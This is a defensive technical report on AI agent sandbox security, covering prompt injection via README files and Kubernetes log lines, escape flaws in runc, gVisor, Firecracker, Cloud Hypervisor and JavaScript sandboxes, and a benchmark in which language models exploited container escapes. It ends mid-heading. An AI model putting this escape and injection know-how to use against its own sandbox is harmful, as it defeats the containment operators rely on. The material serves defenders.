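# Security flaws in AI agent sandboxes, and version pinning as a defence

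## What an agent sandbox consists of and what it must withstand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, such as searching a folder or running a command, and using each result to choose the next step. Many of these actions run code that the model has just written. A sandbox is a restricted environment for that code. The sandbox runtime is the software that runs the code and is meant to keep it away from everything else, and the isolation engine is the part of the runtime that enforces the boundary. The host is the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. An escape occurs when code inside the sandbox gains access to the host or to another sandbox. Some bugs in sandbox runtimes have allowed escapes.

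### Why agents run inside a sandbox

An agent writes code during the run, so nobody can review that code beforehand as they could an ordinary program. The code also depends on what the agent has read. Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which the agent may incorporate into its actions. Practitioners call this prompt injection. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes a version in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. An attacker's program writes a line to a log, and an agent reading the log to diagnose a fault turns the line into a command and executes it with its own credentials. A model can also produce a destructive command by mistake, without any attacker involved.

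On an ordinary server, an intruder must first find a way to run code, and the isolation around the service matters only after that. An agent runs code as its normal work, so anyone who can give it text to read may get code running inside the sandbox without breaking in. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that an adversary fully controls the agent's choices once an injection succeeds. This is pessimistic, since Anthropic designs its models to resist planted instructions, but resistance only makes a successful injection less likely, and the sandbox matters only when that resistance has failed.

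*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products using a threat model that fits a company running its own agents. One operator runs untrusted code, such as Python written by an agent, on infrastructure it trusts. Trust here means that the operator does not expect the host or the people who run it to be hostile. The host's software can still have bugs that need patching.

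This threat model excludes processor side channels, which are attacks that infer secrets from the timing or caching behaviour of a shared processor without crossing the sandbox boundary. Isolation engines do little against them. For example, the *Security Model* for gVisor, Google's isolation engine, leaves the defence to the host's kernel and firmware. Excluding these attacks is harder to justify for a cloud provider that runs many customers' code on one machine, or for anyone who rents out sandboxes to strangers.

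### Five kinds of boundary

To open a file or otherwise reach the outside world, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kinds of sandbox differ in which software receives these calls, and that software must be correct for the sandbox to contain the program.

A language-level sandbox shares the most with its surroundings, because the untrusted code runs in the same process as the program that contains it. V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, can work this way, and so can the Java virtual machine. The code cannot make system calls itself, so to open a file it must call a function supplied by the language runtime or the surrounding program. That function checks the request and opens the file with the privileges of the whole process. If no such function exists, the code cannot open the file. The sandbox's security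 therefore depends on the runtime and on every function exposed to the code. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that Amazon's engineers rejected this approach for Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, because customers needed to run arbitrary Linux programs, not just programs in one language.

An operating-system process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary process that the host's kernel restricts. Anthropic's lightweight runtime uses existing tools for this, bubblewrap on Linux and sandbox-exec on macOS. When the code tries to open a file, the call goes straight to the host kernel, which grants or refuses it according to the paths the operator configured. The sandbox therefore depends on both the kernel and the list of paths being correct. Its weakness is that the code can attack the same kernel that restricts it. gVisor's introduction for security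 researchers describes the workload as "only one system call away from host compromise".

A container also shares the host's kernel, but less of everything else. An engine such as runc builds a private view of files, processes and network, then starts the code inside it. The call to open a file still reaches the host kernel, but the kernel looks the name up in the container's own file tree. This boundary holds only if the kernel, runc and the service that controls runc are all correct.

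Operators can reduce the danger by blocking system calls that the code should not need. Docker, the most familiar container software, blocks about 44 of more than 300 by default. Blocking many more soon breaks programs. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different calls, although a trivial program needs only 15. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov queried the kernel version from inside a container, they got the host's version string, because the container shares the host's kernel. A published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore applies inside the container as it does outside.

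A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the sandboxed code and the host. In gVisor this program, the Sentry, reimplements the Linux system-call interface in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. The Sentry intercepts each system call and handles it with its own code, sometimes without involving the host kernel. For example, when a process requests its ID number, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps.

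Opening a file on the host takes more steps. A helper process called the Gofer prepares the container's file tree and passes the Sentry an open handle to the top of it. When the sandboxed code opens a file, the Sentry makes its own, restricted system call relative to that handle. The call cannot reach above the top of the tree or follow a malicious link out of it. In the original design, the Gofer opened every file, and a filter denied the Sentry all such calls. gVisor (2023) reports that the new default, directfs, made one common file operation more than twice as fast and cut the running time of real workloads by 12 per cent. However, directfs depends more heavily on Linux's own filesystem isolation. The announcement describes security as uncompromised, but gVisor's *Filesystem* documentation states that switching directfs off "increases security". With either setting, an attacker has to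 defeat the Sentry and then get past the host kernel's restrictions on it.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel and few emulated devices. When a program inside it opens a file, this guest kernel looks up the name on a virtual disk. If the data it needs isn't already in memory, the guest kernel requests blocks from the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that reads them from a backing file. The host handles only blocks and is never given the file's name. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the sandbox. Containing the attacker depends on the processor's virtualization features, the host kernel component that uses them (KVM), the monitor, and the host kernel code that the monitor calls.

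Amazon's engineers kept Firecracker's monitor small, at about 50,000 lines of code against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose alternative. KVM adds another 120,000 lines, however, and Agache and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Linux for disk access and scheduling increased the amount of code that must be trusted. A Firecracker microVM starts its application in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory, which removes much of the older case against virtual machines for short tasks. According to Anthropic, gVisor adds roughly no overhead to pure computation but can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower.

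Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of the host kernel each engine uses. On one machine, they ran the same small Python job a hundred times in each product and counted the different system calls the engine's process made to the host. They also checked whether a filter restricted which calls the process could make.

| Engine (product tested) | Kind of boundary | Different host calls observed | Filter on the engine's process |
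|---|---|---|---|
| runc (Daytona) | container | 62 | none |
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 41 | allows 84 calls |
| libkrun (microsandbox) | microVM | 25 | none |
| Firecracker (E2B) | microVM | 13 | allows 55 calls |
| Cloud Hypervisor (Arrakis) | microVM | 8 | on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown |

The counts vary with the kind of boundary, but the filters do not. The results of a second test fit that order even less well. Of 14 kernel features that past exploits have used, code in gVisor could reach 5, code in E2B 7, and code in Arrakis 12, one more than code in the container. Arrakis leaves a virtualization device open to ordinary code in the guest, which the other two microVM products do not appear to do. These totals need careful reading, because a feature reached inside a microVM may belong to the guest kernel rather than the host's. A small attack surface also limits the code an attacker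 can reach, but its size does not show how many bugs that code contains. Still, the label "microVM" is weak evidence of how well a product isolates the code it runs.

### The parts around the engine

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, whether it can break out to the host, and what it can reach over the network. An isolation engine mainly protects the host. Several other components handle the rest, and the sandbox's security depends heavily on whether each one sits inside or outside the boundary.

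Sandboxes differ in whether the agent program itself runs inside them. In UK AISI's evaluation software, the model's tool calls run in the main process, and only the shell commands and Python code they launch run in the sandbox, according to the institute's *Sandboxing* documentation. Anthropic describes a setup for Claude Code, its coding agent, in which the whole agent runs inside the sandbox. This confines more of the system, but it also puts any password or key the agent holds inside the sandbox.

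Shared folders are the most common way through the sandbox boundary. An agent that edits code needs access to it, so the operator shares a host folder with the sandbox. Mounting the folder read-only prevents changes but not disclosure, because project folders often contain passwords, cloud keys or access tokens. A stronger sandbox engine does not protect a folder that the operator has shared. The threat model of containerd, a widely used service for managing containers, lists a virtual-machine sandbox with write access to the host's shared root folder as a route to full host compromise.

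The controlling service starts and stops sandboxes, downloads the images they run from (an image is a packaged file tree with its settings) and passes instructions to the engine. containerd, one such service, runs with root privileges, the highest on the machine, and anyone who can write to its local control socket has in effect root access to the host. It unpacks downloaded images before any sandboxed code starts, so a malicious image can attack the service without having to get past the engine. gVisor's developers note that an exploit in containerd might start a container without gVisor around it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not measure attacks on this layer, so a good result for an engine does not show that the service above it is secure.

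A network proxy on the host controls egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. The sandbox can reach the outside network only through a local channel to this proxy, which forwards requests to destinations on an allowlist and refuses all others. The proxy usually reads the hostname that the client supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so code in the sandbox can sometimes name a permitted host while communicating with another. The code can also always send data to a destination on the allowlist.

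A credential broker keeps keys out of the sandbox. The agent sends a request without a key, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key and forwards the request. gVisor's Gofer began with the same reasoning. Google's engineers assumed that an attacker might take over the sandbox, so they kept credentials for the company's remote file systems out of it and had a trusted proxy outside fetch the files. A broker stops code in the sandbox from stealing the key but not from misusing it, because the code can still send any request that the broker will forward.

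### Flaws, misconfigurations and how people name them

Some sandboxes fail because the software has a flaw, and others because somebody configured them to be open. containerd's maintainers call it a flaw when sandboxed code gains more than the configuration granted. If an operator starts a container with broad access to the host and the code uses that access, the software has worked as designed. The maintainers apply the same test to values hidden inside a downloaded image, and they consider it a flaw if the service treats such a value as though the operator had set it.

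A new version fixes a flaw in the software, but a misconfiguration remains through every upgrade until someone changes the setting. This distinction is less clear when a product chooses settings for the operator. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default system-call filter, and that an operator cannot restore the filter without editing Daytona's source code. Upgrading runc would not fix this, but a new release of Daytona could.

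An advisory is a public notice that names a flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it. A CVE is a public identifier for a single flaw, which lets separate advisories refer to the same problem. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10 that doesn't account for how a particular operator has deployed the software. Some projects also rate severity in words, or use words instead of a score. containerd's maintainers reserve "critical" for outcomes such as a complete escape to the host.

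A tag is a readable label on an image, such as a version number, and its publisher can move it to a different image at any time. A digest is a cryptographic hash calculated from the contents, so it identifies one exact file or image. A version pin is a setting that fixes the exact version of a component until someone changes it. A pin that uses a digest keeps selecting the same contents even if the publisher moves the tag. Pinning can also keep a flawed version in place. CVE-2025-47290, a flaw in how containerd unpacks images, appeared in version 2.1.0 and was fixed in 2.1.1. Operators who had pinned an earlier release were never exposed to it, but those who had pinned 2.1.0 remained exposed until they changed the pin.

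## Escape flaws in containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

Every kind of engine has had serious published flaws, and the type of flaw tends to depend on what the engine does. For the 24 months to 20 May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 11 published flaws in the engines behind their five products. The Linux kernel, on which all five engines depend, had about 3,500 in the same period.

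### Eleven flaws in five engines

The count is part of a wider comparison in which Andronchik and Lokhmakov left each product at its default settings and compared six properties: how much of the host kernel an engine uses, what host information is visible inside a sandbox, which extra protections an operator can add, the record of published flaws, how soon fixes arrive, and how the developers search for bugs automatically. They did not run known exploits against the products because, they argued, an exploit tests one bug and not a type of bug. They also did not combine the results into a ranking, because operators weigh these properties differently.

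For the flaw count they worked from public databases, project advisories and vendor trackers, and sorted each flaw by what an attacker would gain.

| Engine | Kind of boundary | Published flaws in 24 months | What an attacker could gain, as the study classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | container | 4 | escape in all four, one of them limited |
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 3 | host information in two, more privilege inside the sandbox in one |
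| Firecracker | microVM | 2 | escape in both, one of them potential |
| Cloud Hypervisor | microVM | 2 | potential escape in one, host data in the other |
| libkrun | microVM | 0 | |

In this section, a potential escape is a flaw that gives an attacker a foothold in a host process, but for which nobody has published a complete attack.

These numbers are too small to rank the engines. runc is almost eleven years old and very widely used, so more people have had reason to examine it. The kernel figure includes flaws in every part of the kernel, even drivers that no sandbox touches, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try to sort the thousands of entries to find the escapes. It also grows as late entries reach the database. The number recorded for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 within six weeks. Still, if only one in a hundred of these kernel flaws were usable from inside a container, there would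 be 35, compared with four in runc.

### Containers: privileged work on untrusted files

runc does its most dangerous work before the sandboxed program starts. Running as root on the host, it assembles the container's file tree, mounts folders and devices into it (that is, attaches them at chosen places), hides the files that the container should not touch, and then launches the program. The tree comes from an image, which an attacker may have written. Another container that shares a folder with the new one may also change files while runc is still working.

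Runc performs privileged operations on files by name, and an attacker can influence which file a name refers to. The name may be a symbolic link, which redirects to another path. If the link changes after runc checks it but before runc uses it, runc acts on the wrong file, a flaw known as a race condition.

The files that matter most are in /proc, also known as procfs. The kernel generates these files on request instead of storing them on disk. It uses them to report on running processes and to accept changes to its own settings. Some of those settings govern the whole machine, so a program that can write to them can take over the host. A microVM has its own kernel and therefore its own /proc, but a container's /proc comes from the host kernel, so runc has to cover the dangerous entries or make them read-only.

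Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three flaws in runc. Each can let code in a container write to kernel settings that runc should have blocked, and so gain full control of the host. Sarai, who maintains runc, gave each a severity score of 7.3.

- CVE-2025-31133 is in the covering itself. runc hides a sensitive file by mounting a harmless one over it, but it did not make sure that the harmless file was genuine. An attacker could end up with a kernel setting open for writing.
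- CVE-2025-52565 is the same kind of mistake in the code that sets up the container's console, its text terminal.
- CVE-2025-52881 concerns runc's own writes to /proc. While starting a container, runc writes a label that tells AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux security modules, how to restrict the process. An attacker could divert that write, so that the restriction never took effect, or divert a write towards a setting of the host.

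The flaws are more dangerous in combination. AppArmor's usual profile stops CVE-2025-31133 but not CVE-2025-52565, while SELinux's default policy stops CVE-2025-52565 but not CVE-2025-31133. CVE-2025-52881 can bypass both modules. According to OSV, a public database that carries the project's advisories, an attacker could also achieve most of the same goals with the diverted write alone.

All three attacks depend on starting a container with a custom mount configuration. Sarai therefore considers operators safe if they run no images from unknown sources. This precaution is less effective for a service that builds images from projects its agents have downloaded, because a Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, can also specify mounts. Such a service may be exposed even if nobody chose an untrusted image.

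Operators can reduce the danger without upgrading. They can use a user namespace, a Linux feature that maps the container's root account to an unprivileged account on the host. Ordinary file permissions then prevent the write used in the covering and console flaws. Running the program as a non-root user inside the container has the same effect. For CVE-2025-52881, runc itself has to run without root privileges, because runc performs the dangerous write.

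The fixes are in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, and consist of more than 20 overlapping patches that the maintainers did not separate by flaw. Pinning an older version protected against the containerd flaw that first appeared in version 2.1.0, but not against these flaws. CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52881 affect every known earlier version of runc, and CVE-2025-52565 goes back to 1.0.0-rc3.

runc has had flaws of this type before. runc's own list of advisories includes a race involving procfs and a shared folder, published in January 2020, and a high-severity flaw of May 2021 that let mounts land outside the container's file tree. Andronchik and Lokhmakov add two procfs flaws from 2023, one of which was a regression, meaning that a later change had reopened an old hole. Over runc's whole life they classify 13 of 16 published flaws as escapes.

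CVE-2025-52881 arose from a gap left by the fix for an earlier flaw of the same kind. That fix made runc check that it was writing to a real procfs file, but not that it was the right one. Sarai mentions both CVE-2019-16884 and CVE-2019-19921 as the predecessor, while Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) lists only CVE-2019-16884 and describes its fix as incomplete. The maintainers knew about the gap and had discussed it at conferences as future work, but researchers reported the flaw before a more thorough repair was ready.

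The maintainers then audited every write operation in runc and found no others that worried them. In June 2026, a related mistake came to light in code that creates and deletes files. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes how a malicious image could make runc create a few links, or delete a file with one particular name, in a folder on the host. The attacker cannot choose the links' names or targets, so the likely damage is small. Sarai scored the flaw at 3.3 and published it without advance notice to vendors. Docker prepares images in a way that prevents the attack, but Podman (a similar tool) and containerd do not. Versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 of runc fix the flaw.

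Several people found CVE-2026-41579 independently. Sarai credits a researcher called Davias with the first report. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc*, an unreleased Anthropic model also found the flaw. That finding went to the maintainer on 16 April 2026, and Anthropic made it public on 17 August.

Replacing runc with another container engine does not remove the problem. When the November flaws came out, Sarai understood that two alternatives, crun and youki, had similar ones, and called them "very easy-to-make logic flaws". crun also had a counterpart to the June flaw. A safer programming language would not have helped much. runc is written in Go and youki in Rust, and both languages prevent most memory errors, but these were logic errors that made the engines act on the wrong file. The developers of LXC, an older container system, regard containers without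 user namespaces as fundamentally insecure, so they do not treat escapes from them as security flaws.

containerd's maintainers refer reports about runc and the kernel to the projects concerned, and leave it to the orchestrator, the system that schedules containers, to put untrusted code behind something stronger such as gVisor. They describe escapes as a recurring class of flaw and add that public exploits tend to work very reliably once a flaw is known. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a benchmark from UK AISI, found that language models could exploit known weaknesses planted in container sandboxes, and that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, saturated the public set.

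### gVisor: leaks more often than escapes

gVisor's recent flaws mostly disclose information, and its design goes a long way to explain this. The Sentry has to reproduce a great deal of kernel behaviour, including network connections, random numbers and reports about the machine. When it gets some of this wrong, the usual result is a wrong or revealing answer inside the sandbox. An escape also requires getting past the host's restrictions on the Sentry, which one bug seldom allows.

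Two of the three flaws that Andronchik and Lokhmakov list arose because the Sentry's network code used random numbers that were too predictable for security purposes. CVE-2024-10026 disclosed a local network address and an identifier that stays the same until the machine restarts. CVE-2024-10603 made the port numbers of outgoing connections predictable. Neither gives an attacker control of anything on the host, but the stable identifier could help someone recognise the same machine from different sandboxes. That matters more to a provider with many customers than to a company that runs its own agents.

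The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-2713, was in how gVisor handled file capabilities, which are attributes of a program file that give the program some of root's privileges. The flaw let a program gain privileges inside the sandbox but not outside it.

gVisor has had one published escape, CVE-2018-16359. A gap in its system-call filter in early 2018 let sandboxed code rename files on the host. The absence of any since then is encouraging, though the record may be incomplete. Google often ships a fix months before it publishes the flaw, and bugs that its own testing catches may never receive an identifier. The random-number weakness has also outlived its original fixes. In April 2026 the developers corrected five more places in the code that had it, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov advise operators to expect further flaws of this type.

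They also tested disclosure directly by running 28 checks in each sandbox, such as reading the processor model or the amount of memory, and comparing the results with the host's.

| Product | Kind of boundary | Checks that disclosed host information |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | microVM | 0 |
| microsandbox | microVM | 0 |
| Arrakis | microVM | 1 |
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 2 |
| Daytona | container | 10 |

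gVisor disclosed the host's total memory and the product name stored in its firmware, because the Sentry does not yet substitute its own values for those two. Arrakis disclosed the processor model, which an operator can hide with a setting. The container's ten disclosures included the serial numbers of the host's disks. Most of them follow from sharing a kernel, and no patch to runc would be expected to end them. None of these disclosures counts as a published flaw, but they fit the pattern in gVisor's record, in which the gaps are mainly values that the Sentry reports and should not.

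### MicroVMs: virtual devices and files on the host

Most attacks from inside a microVM get no further than the guest kernel. But that kernel needs a disk and a network connection, which the monitor provides through virtual devices it emulates on the host. These devices usually follow virtio, a standard in which the guest places requests in a queue in memory and the monitor picks them up.

This design is prone to flaws because the guest controls the contents of the queue and parts of its configuration, and can change them at unexpected times. If the monitor relies on a length or position that is no longer valid, it may read or write the wrong part of its own memory. The monitor is a process on the host, so an attacker who controls it has escaped the virtual machine.

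CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker is a flaw of this type. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a write outside the intended memory in the code that connects virtio devices to the guest. Someone with root privileges in the guest could use it to crash the monitor or potentially run code on the host. According to *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, running code on the host takes further preconditions, such as a custom guest kernel or certain configurations of snapshots (saved states from which a microVM can resume). The flaw affects versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it.

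These preconditions lower the risk, but an operator should check them before dismissing the flaw. Many services use snapshots to start sandboxes quickly, and root access in the guest is also common. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that microsandbox and Arrakis run sandboxed code as root by default, although neither uses Firecracker.

CVE-2026-1386 is in the jailer, a separate program that comes with Firecracker and starts the monitor inside further Linux restrictions. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer a second line of defence in case someone gets out of the microVM. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the attacker as a local user on the host who can already write to the folders prepared for the jailer. If the jailer runs as root, that user could make it overwrite other files on the host as it starts. Firecracker versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fix the flaw, which has a severity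 score of 6.0.

CVE-2026-1386 lets an attacker damage the host, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov count it as an escape. However, the attacker starts on the host, not in the guest, so it is not an escape from the microVM in the usual sense. That leaves Firecracker with one potential escape in the 24 months. Its record before 2026 was good, but not as clean as Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest. They present the two flaws as Firecracker's first of this severity class, yet their own history of the engine includes a buffer overflow from before 2021 that they label a potential escape.

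Andronchik and Lokhmakov report one flaw in a virtual device of Cloud Hypervisor, the engine in Arrakis, and one in its handling of disk files. The first, CVE-2026-45782, is a use-after-free in the virtual disk, meaning that the program keeps using memory it has already released. It affects the default configuration and has a severity score of 8.9. According to the project's advisory, as they quote it, an attacker could use the flaw to escape fully from guest to host. A member of the security team at Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, found the flaw in a manual audit. Cloud Hypervisor 51.2 and 52.0, both released on 14 May 2026, contain the fix.

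CVE-2026-27211 could expose host data to the guest through misuse of a disk-image feature, without any memory error. Some disk-image formats let an image name another file that holds part of its data, and the monitor then opens that file on the host. Versions 50.1 and 51.0, released on 20 February 2026, fix the flaw. Public records differ on whether its severity was high or critical.

The two flaws appeared within 84 days of each other. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think this may reflect a period of closer scrutiny rather than a decline in the code's quality.

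Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are both written in Rust, but each has had a memory error. A virtual machine monitor must handle raw guest memory, and some of that code has to run outside Rust's safety checks. The flaws in the jailer and in disk images are more like runc's, because in each a program on the host handled a file it should not have touched. A virtual machine puts most of the shared kernel out of an attacker's reach, but its files still have to be prepared on the host, where the same mistakes can happen as with a container.

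### Why a small surface did not protect Firecracker

Firecracker did well in measurements of how much of the host kernel an engine uses, and its filter permits fewer system calls than gVisor's. The guest's workload has little effect on the range of calls Firecracker makes to the host. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov replaced a trivial command with a job that loads Python's data libraries, Firecracker still made 13 different calls, while gVisor's count rose from 33 to 41 and runc's from 57 to 62.

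The test of 14 kernel features gave a similar result. The features include io_uring, which queues disk and network operations, and BPF, which loads small programs into the kernel. Code in E2B, which uses Firecracker, could reach seven of them, while code in microsandbox could reach 11, as many as in the container. Only gVisor exposed fewer than E2B, and several features are unavailable there simply because the Sentry does not implement them.

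Being able to reach a feature does not mean being able to exploit it. The container's result also reflects Daytona's use of privileged mode, and an ordinary Docker container would probably allow access to fewer than 11 features.

None of these measurements covers the code that contained CVE-2026-5747. The system-call filter restricts which calls the monitor can make to the host kernel, but the flaw was in the monitor's own device code, which the guest must be able to reach to use a disk or network. Andronchik and Lokhmakov explain the flaw as a bug in the part of the kernel that the filter still allows, which conflicts with AWS's description of a flaw in Firecracker's own virtio code.

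A stricter filter could not have prevented the flaw, because the faulty write happens inside the monitor's memory and needs no forbidden system call. Once an attacker has taken over the monitor, however, the filter restricts which system calls they can make. The jailer limits the damage further if it has no flaw of its own. CVE-2026-1386 did not show up in the measurements either, because they start from code inside the sandbox and that attack starts on the host.

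Small programs also grow. Amazon's engineers counted about 50,000 lines of code in Firecracker in 2020, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov put it at 85,000, though they may have counted differently. The earliest version affected by CVE-2026-5747 is 1.13.0, which suggests that newer code introduced the flaw.

### Fuzzing, and libkrun's empty record

Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program large amounts of generated input and watching for crashes. Continuous fuzzing usually removes the bugs that are easiest to find, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for public evidence that each engine is fuzzed continuously.

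gVisor was well ahead of the others. Google runs syzkaller, a fuzzer for system calls, against it continuously and publishes the results, as it does for the Linux kernel. Researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University have also built a fuzzer specifically for gVisor.

Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written fuzzing programs for 18 parts of the code, but their automated checks compile these programs without running them. One of the programs covers the virtual disk, where somebody found CVE-2026-45782 by hand. Running that program might have exposed the flaw earlier.

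runc has two fuzzing programs, which OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for open-source projects, can run. To judge by their names, they test how runc reads user names and configuration data, and neither covers mounts. Fuzzing of this sort would be a poor way to find runc's typical flaws in any case, because those depend on when a file changes and not on malformed input.

Firecracker's public code contains no fuzzer, only a build option that makes the program behave predictably for anyone who wants to fuzz it. Amazon may well run fuzzers privately. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that they could see only public work, so their findings are a minimum for every engine.

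They also traced five published flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor to the people who found them, and saw no sign that a fuzzer had found any. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because when a fuzzer catches a bug early, the developers often fix it without requesting a CVE. A list of CVEs therefore leaves out many of the bugs that fuzzers find.

libkrun, the engine in microsandbox, has no published flaws. It also has no public fuzzing, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of its security. They consider three explanations for the empty record. The code may have no serious bugs, which is improbable for 72,000 lines. The developers may have fixed bugs without announcing them. Or nobody has looked hard, which they think is the likeliest. libkrun is less than six years old and has about 2,100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of how many developers follow a project. runc has 13,200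 and Firecracker 34,200.

For these reasons they leave libkrun out of their ordering of engines by published flaws, and libkrun's design supports that decision. It runs virtual machines and has to serve their devices, and the code that does this in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor has had memory errors. The libkrun process also runs without a system-call filter, so an attacker who exploited such an error would face fewer restrictions afterwards. Microsandbox's clean record is little reason to choose it, because there is no public evidence that anyone has looked for these flaws.

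### One kernel flaw in each kind of sandbox

CVE-2026-31431 is a flaw in the Linux kernel's encryption code, with a severity score of 7.8. An ordinary program can reach it through a special type of socket (a communication channel provided by the kernel). Andronchik and Lokhmakov use it to show how the bug's consequences depend on which kernel handles the program's requests.

The host kernel handles a container's system calls, so a successful attack compromises the host and every other container on it unless a filter blocks that type of socket. The operator has to update the host's kernel, because a new version of runc doesn't fix the flaw.

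In a microVM, the guest kernel handles the program's system calls, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the guest but is still inside the sandbox. The operator must patch the guest kernel as well as the host kernel, because a flaw in the guest can supply part of an escape. CVE-2026-5747, for example, requires root in the guest, which an unprivileged program can get by exploiting a guest kernel flaw. Guest kernel updates are easy to neglect because a flaw confined to the guest looks harmless.

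In gVisor, the Sentry answers requests of this type. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's classification of the flaw suggests that the Sentry does not pass them on to the host, so CVE-2026-31431 largely does not apply to code in the sandbox. They report the same pattern for two earlier kernel flaws, CVE-2024-50264 and CVE-2025-21756, both in the sockets that virtual machines use to communicate with their host. The host still needs the patch for CVE-2026-31431 to protect everything else that runs on it.

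A serious flaw in KVM, another part of the kernel, could reverse this order. MicroVMs depend on KVM, so the flaw could let a guest attack the host directly, while an ordinary container with no access to KVM would be unaffected.

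## Flaws in language-level sandboxes and in coding-agent tools

A language-level sandbox runs untrusted code in the same process as the program that confines it, so it confines the code by controlling which objects the code can access. Coding agents usually run their commands in a stronger sandbox, but the tools around that sandbox have failed in a similar way, because a trusted program outside it acted on what the confined code gave it.

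### How one object undoes a language-level sandbox

Most objects in JavaScript have a link to a prototype, a parent object from which they inherit behaviour. By following these links, code can get from an ordinary object to the function that constructed it, and from there to Function, a built-in that turns text into running code. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, can create a separate set of these built-ins, called a realm, within one process. Code that has only objects from the sandbox's realm can reach only the sandbox's Function, and anything it compiles with that stays confined. But if it gets an object from the host program's realm, it can reach the host's Function and compile code that can use the program's files, network connection and environment variables (settings a process receives when it starts), where operators often keep keys.

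Such a sandbox therefore has to intercept every object that crosses over from the host program. Agents make this harder because they write code largely to call tools. Each tool is a function in the host program, and each call returns a result or an error, so objects cross over constantly and the sandbox has more chances to miss one.

enclave-vm is a JavaScript sandbox designed for code written by AI agents. Three escapes from it became public within 43 days in early 2026.

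| Flaw | Published | Severity score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22686 | 13 January | 10 | 2.7.0 |
| CVE-2026-25533 | 6 February | 6.4 | 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-27597 | 25 February | 10 | 2.11.1 |

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22686*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a failed tool call gave sandboxed code an error object that still belonged to the host program's realm. The code could deliberately cause such a failure and use the object to run any code in the host process. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-22686* (2026) lists the flaw with a score of 10.

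CVE-2026-25533 involved gaps in three of enclave-vm's protections, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25533* (2026). Its inspection of the code's structure before execution could miss a property name that the code worked out only while running. Its hardening of error objects did not cover some odd behaviour of vm, the Node.js module that creates the separate realm. Code could also use references to host objects to get round the block on Function. Researchers had probably described such escapes long before, since NVD's *CVE-2026-25533* (2026) links to *SandDriller*, a 2023 USENIX Security paper, as a technical description.

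OSV's *CVE-2026-27597* (2026) gives the outcome of the February flaw with the score of 10 (an attacker can run code outside the sandbox) and the fixed version, but not the mechanism. It names the package as @enclave-vm/core, whereas the other two entries refer to enclave-vm, so an operator who searches for advisories by package name could miss some of them.

The score of 6.4 for CVE-2026-25533 is misleading if an operator uses scores to decide what to upgrade first, because all three flaws let code out of the sandbox. The scorer used a newer version of CVSS, treated the attack as local, and recorded no harm to the sandbox itself but high harm to the systems beyond it, which are what the operator wanted to protect. The entry's formal category, "infinite loop", also suggests a hang rather than an escape.

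An operator who installed each fixed version on the day of its advisory would still have been running a sandbox with an escape in it every day between upgrades. Version 2.7.0 already contained the flaw that became public on 6 February, and 2.10.1 contained the one that became public on 25 February. The exposure window, which runs from disclosure to the fix, would have been close to zero each time, but somebody else might have found either flaw before it was disclosed. Upgrading promptly still helped, because attackers find a published flaw far more easily than an unpublished one. Staying on an older version would not have helped, because OSV lists all earlier versions as affected by both February flaws.

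vm2, an older JavaScript library of the same kind, had its own series of escape flaws in 2026. Its users face much the same problem as enclave-vm's. A new release closes the published routes out of the sandbox, but a series like this is a reason to expect more of them, and an operator who reacts only to advisories will be upgrading again soon.

Prompt upgrading could not protect users of Terrarium, a sandbox from the AI company Cohere for Python code written by language models. Nobody was maintaining it when CVE-2026-5752 became public, and no fixed version existed. A tool that only checks whether a component is on its newest release would have reported Terrarium as up to date. Operators could only replace it or run the whole process inside a container or a microVM, so that code escaping the language-level sandbox would still be confined. This second boundary would be sensible for enclave-vm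 and vm2 as well, because a leaked object would then compromise one process rather than the host, provided that the process holds no valuable keys.

### Claude Cowork and the shared disk

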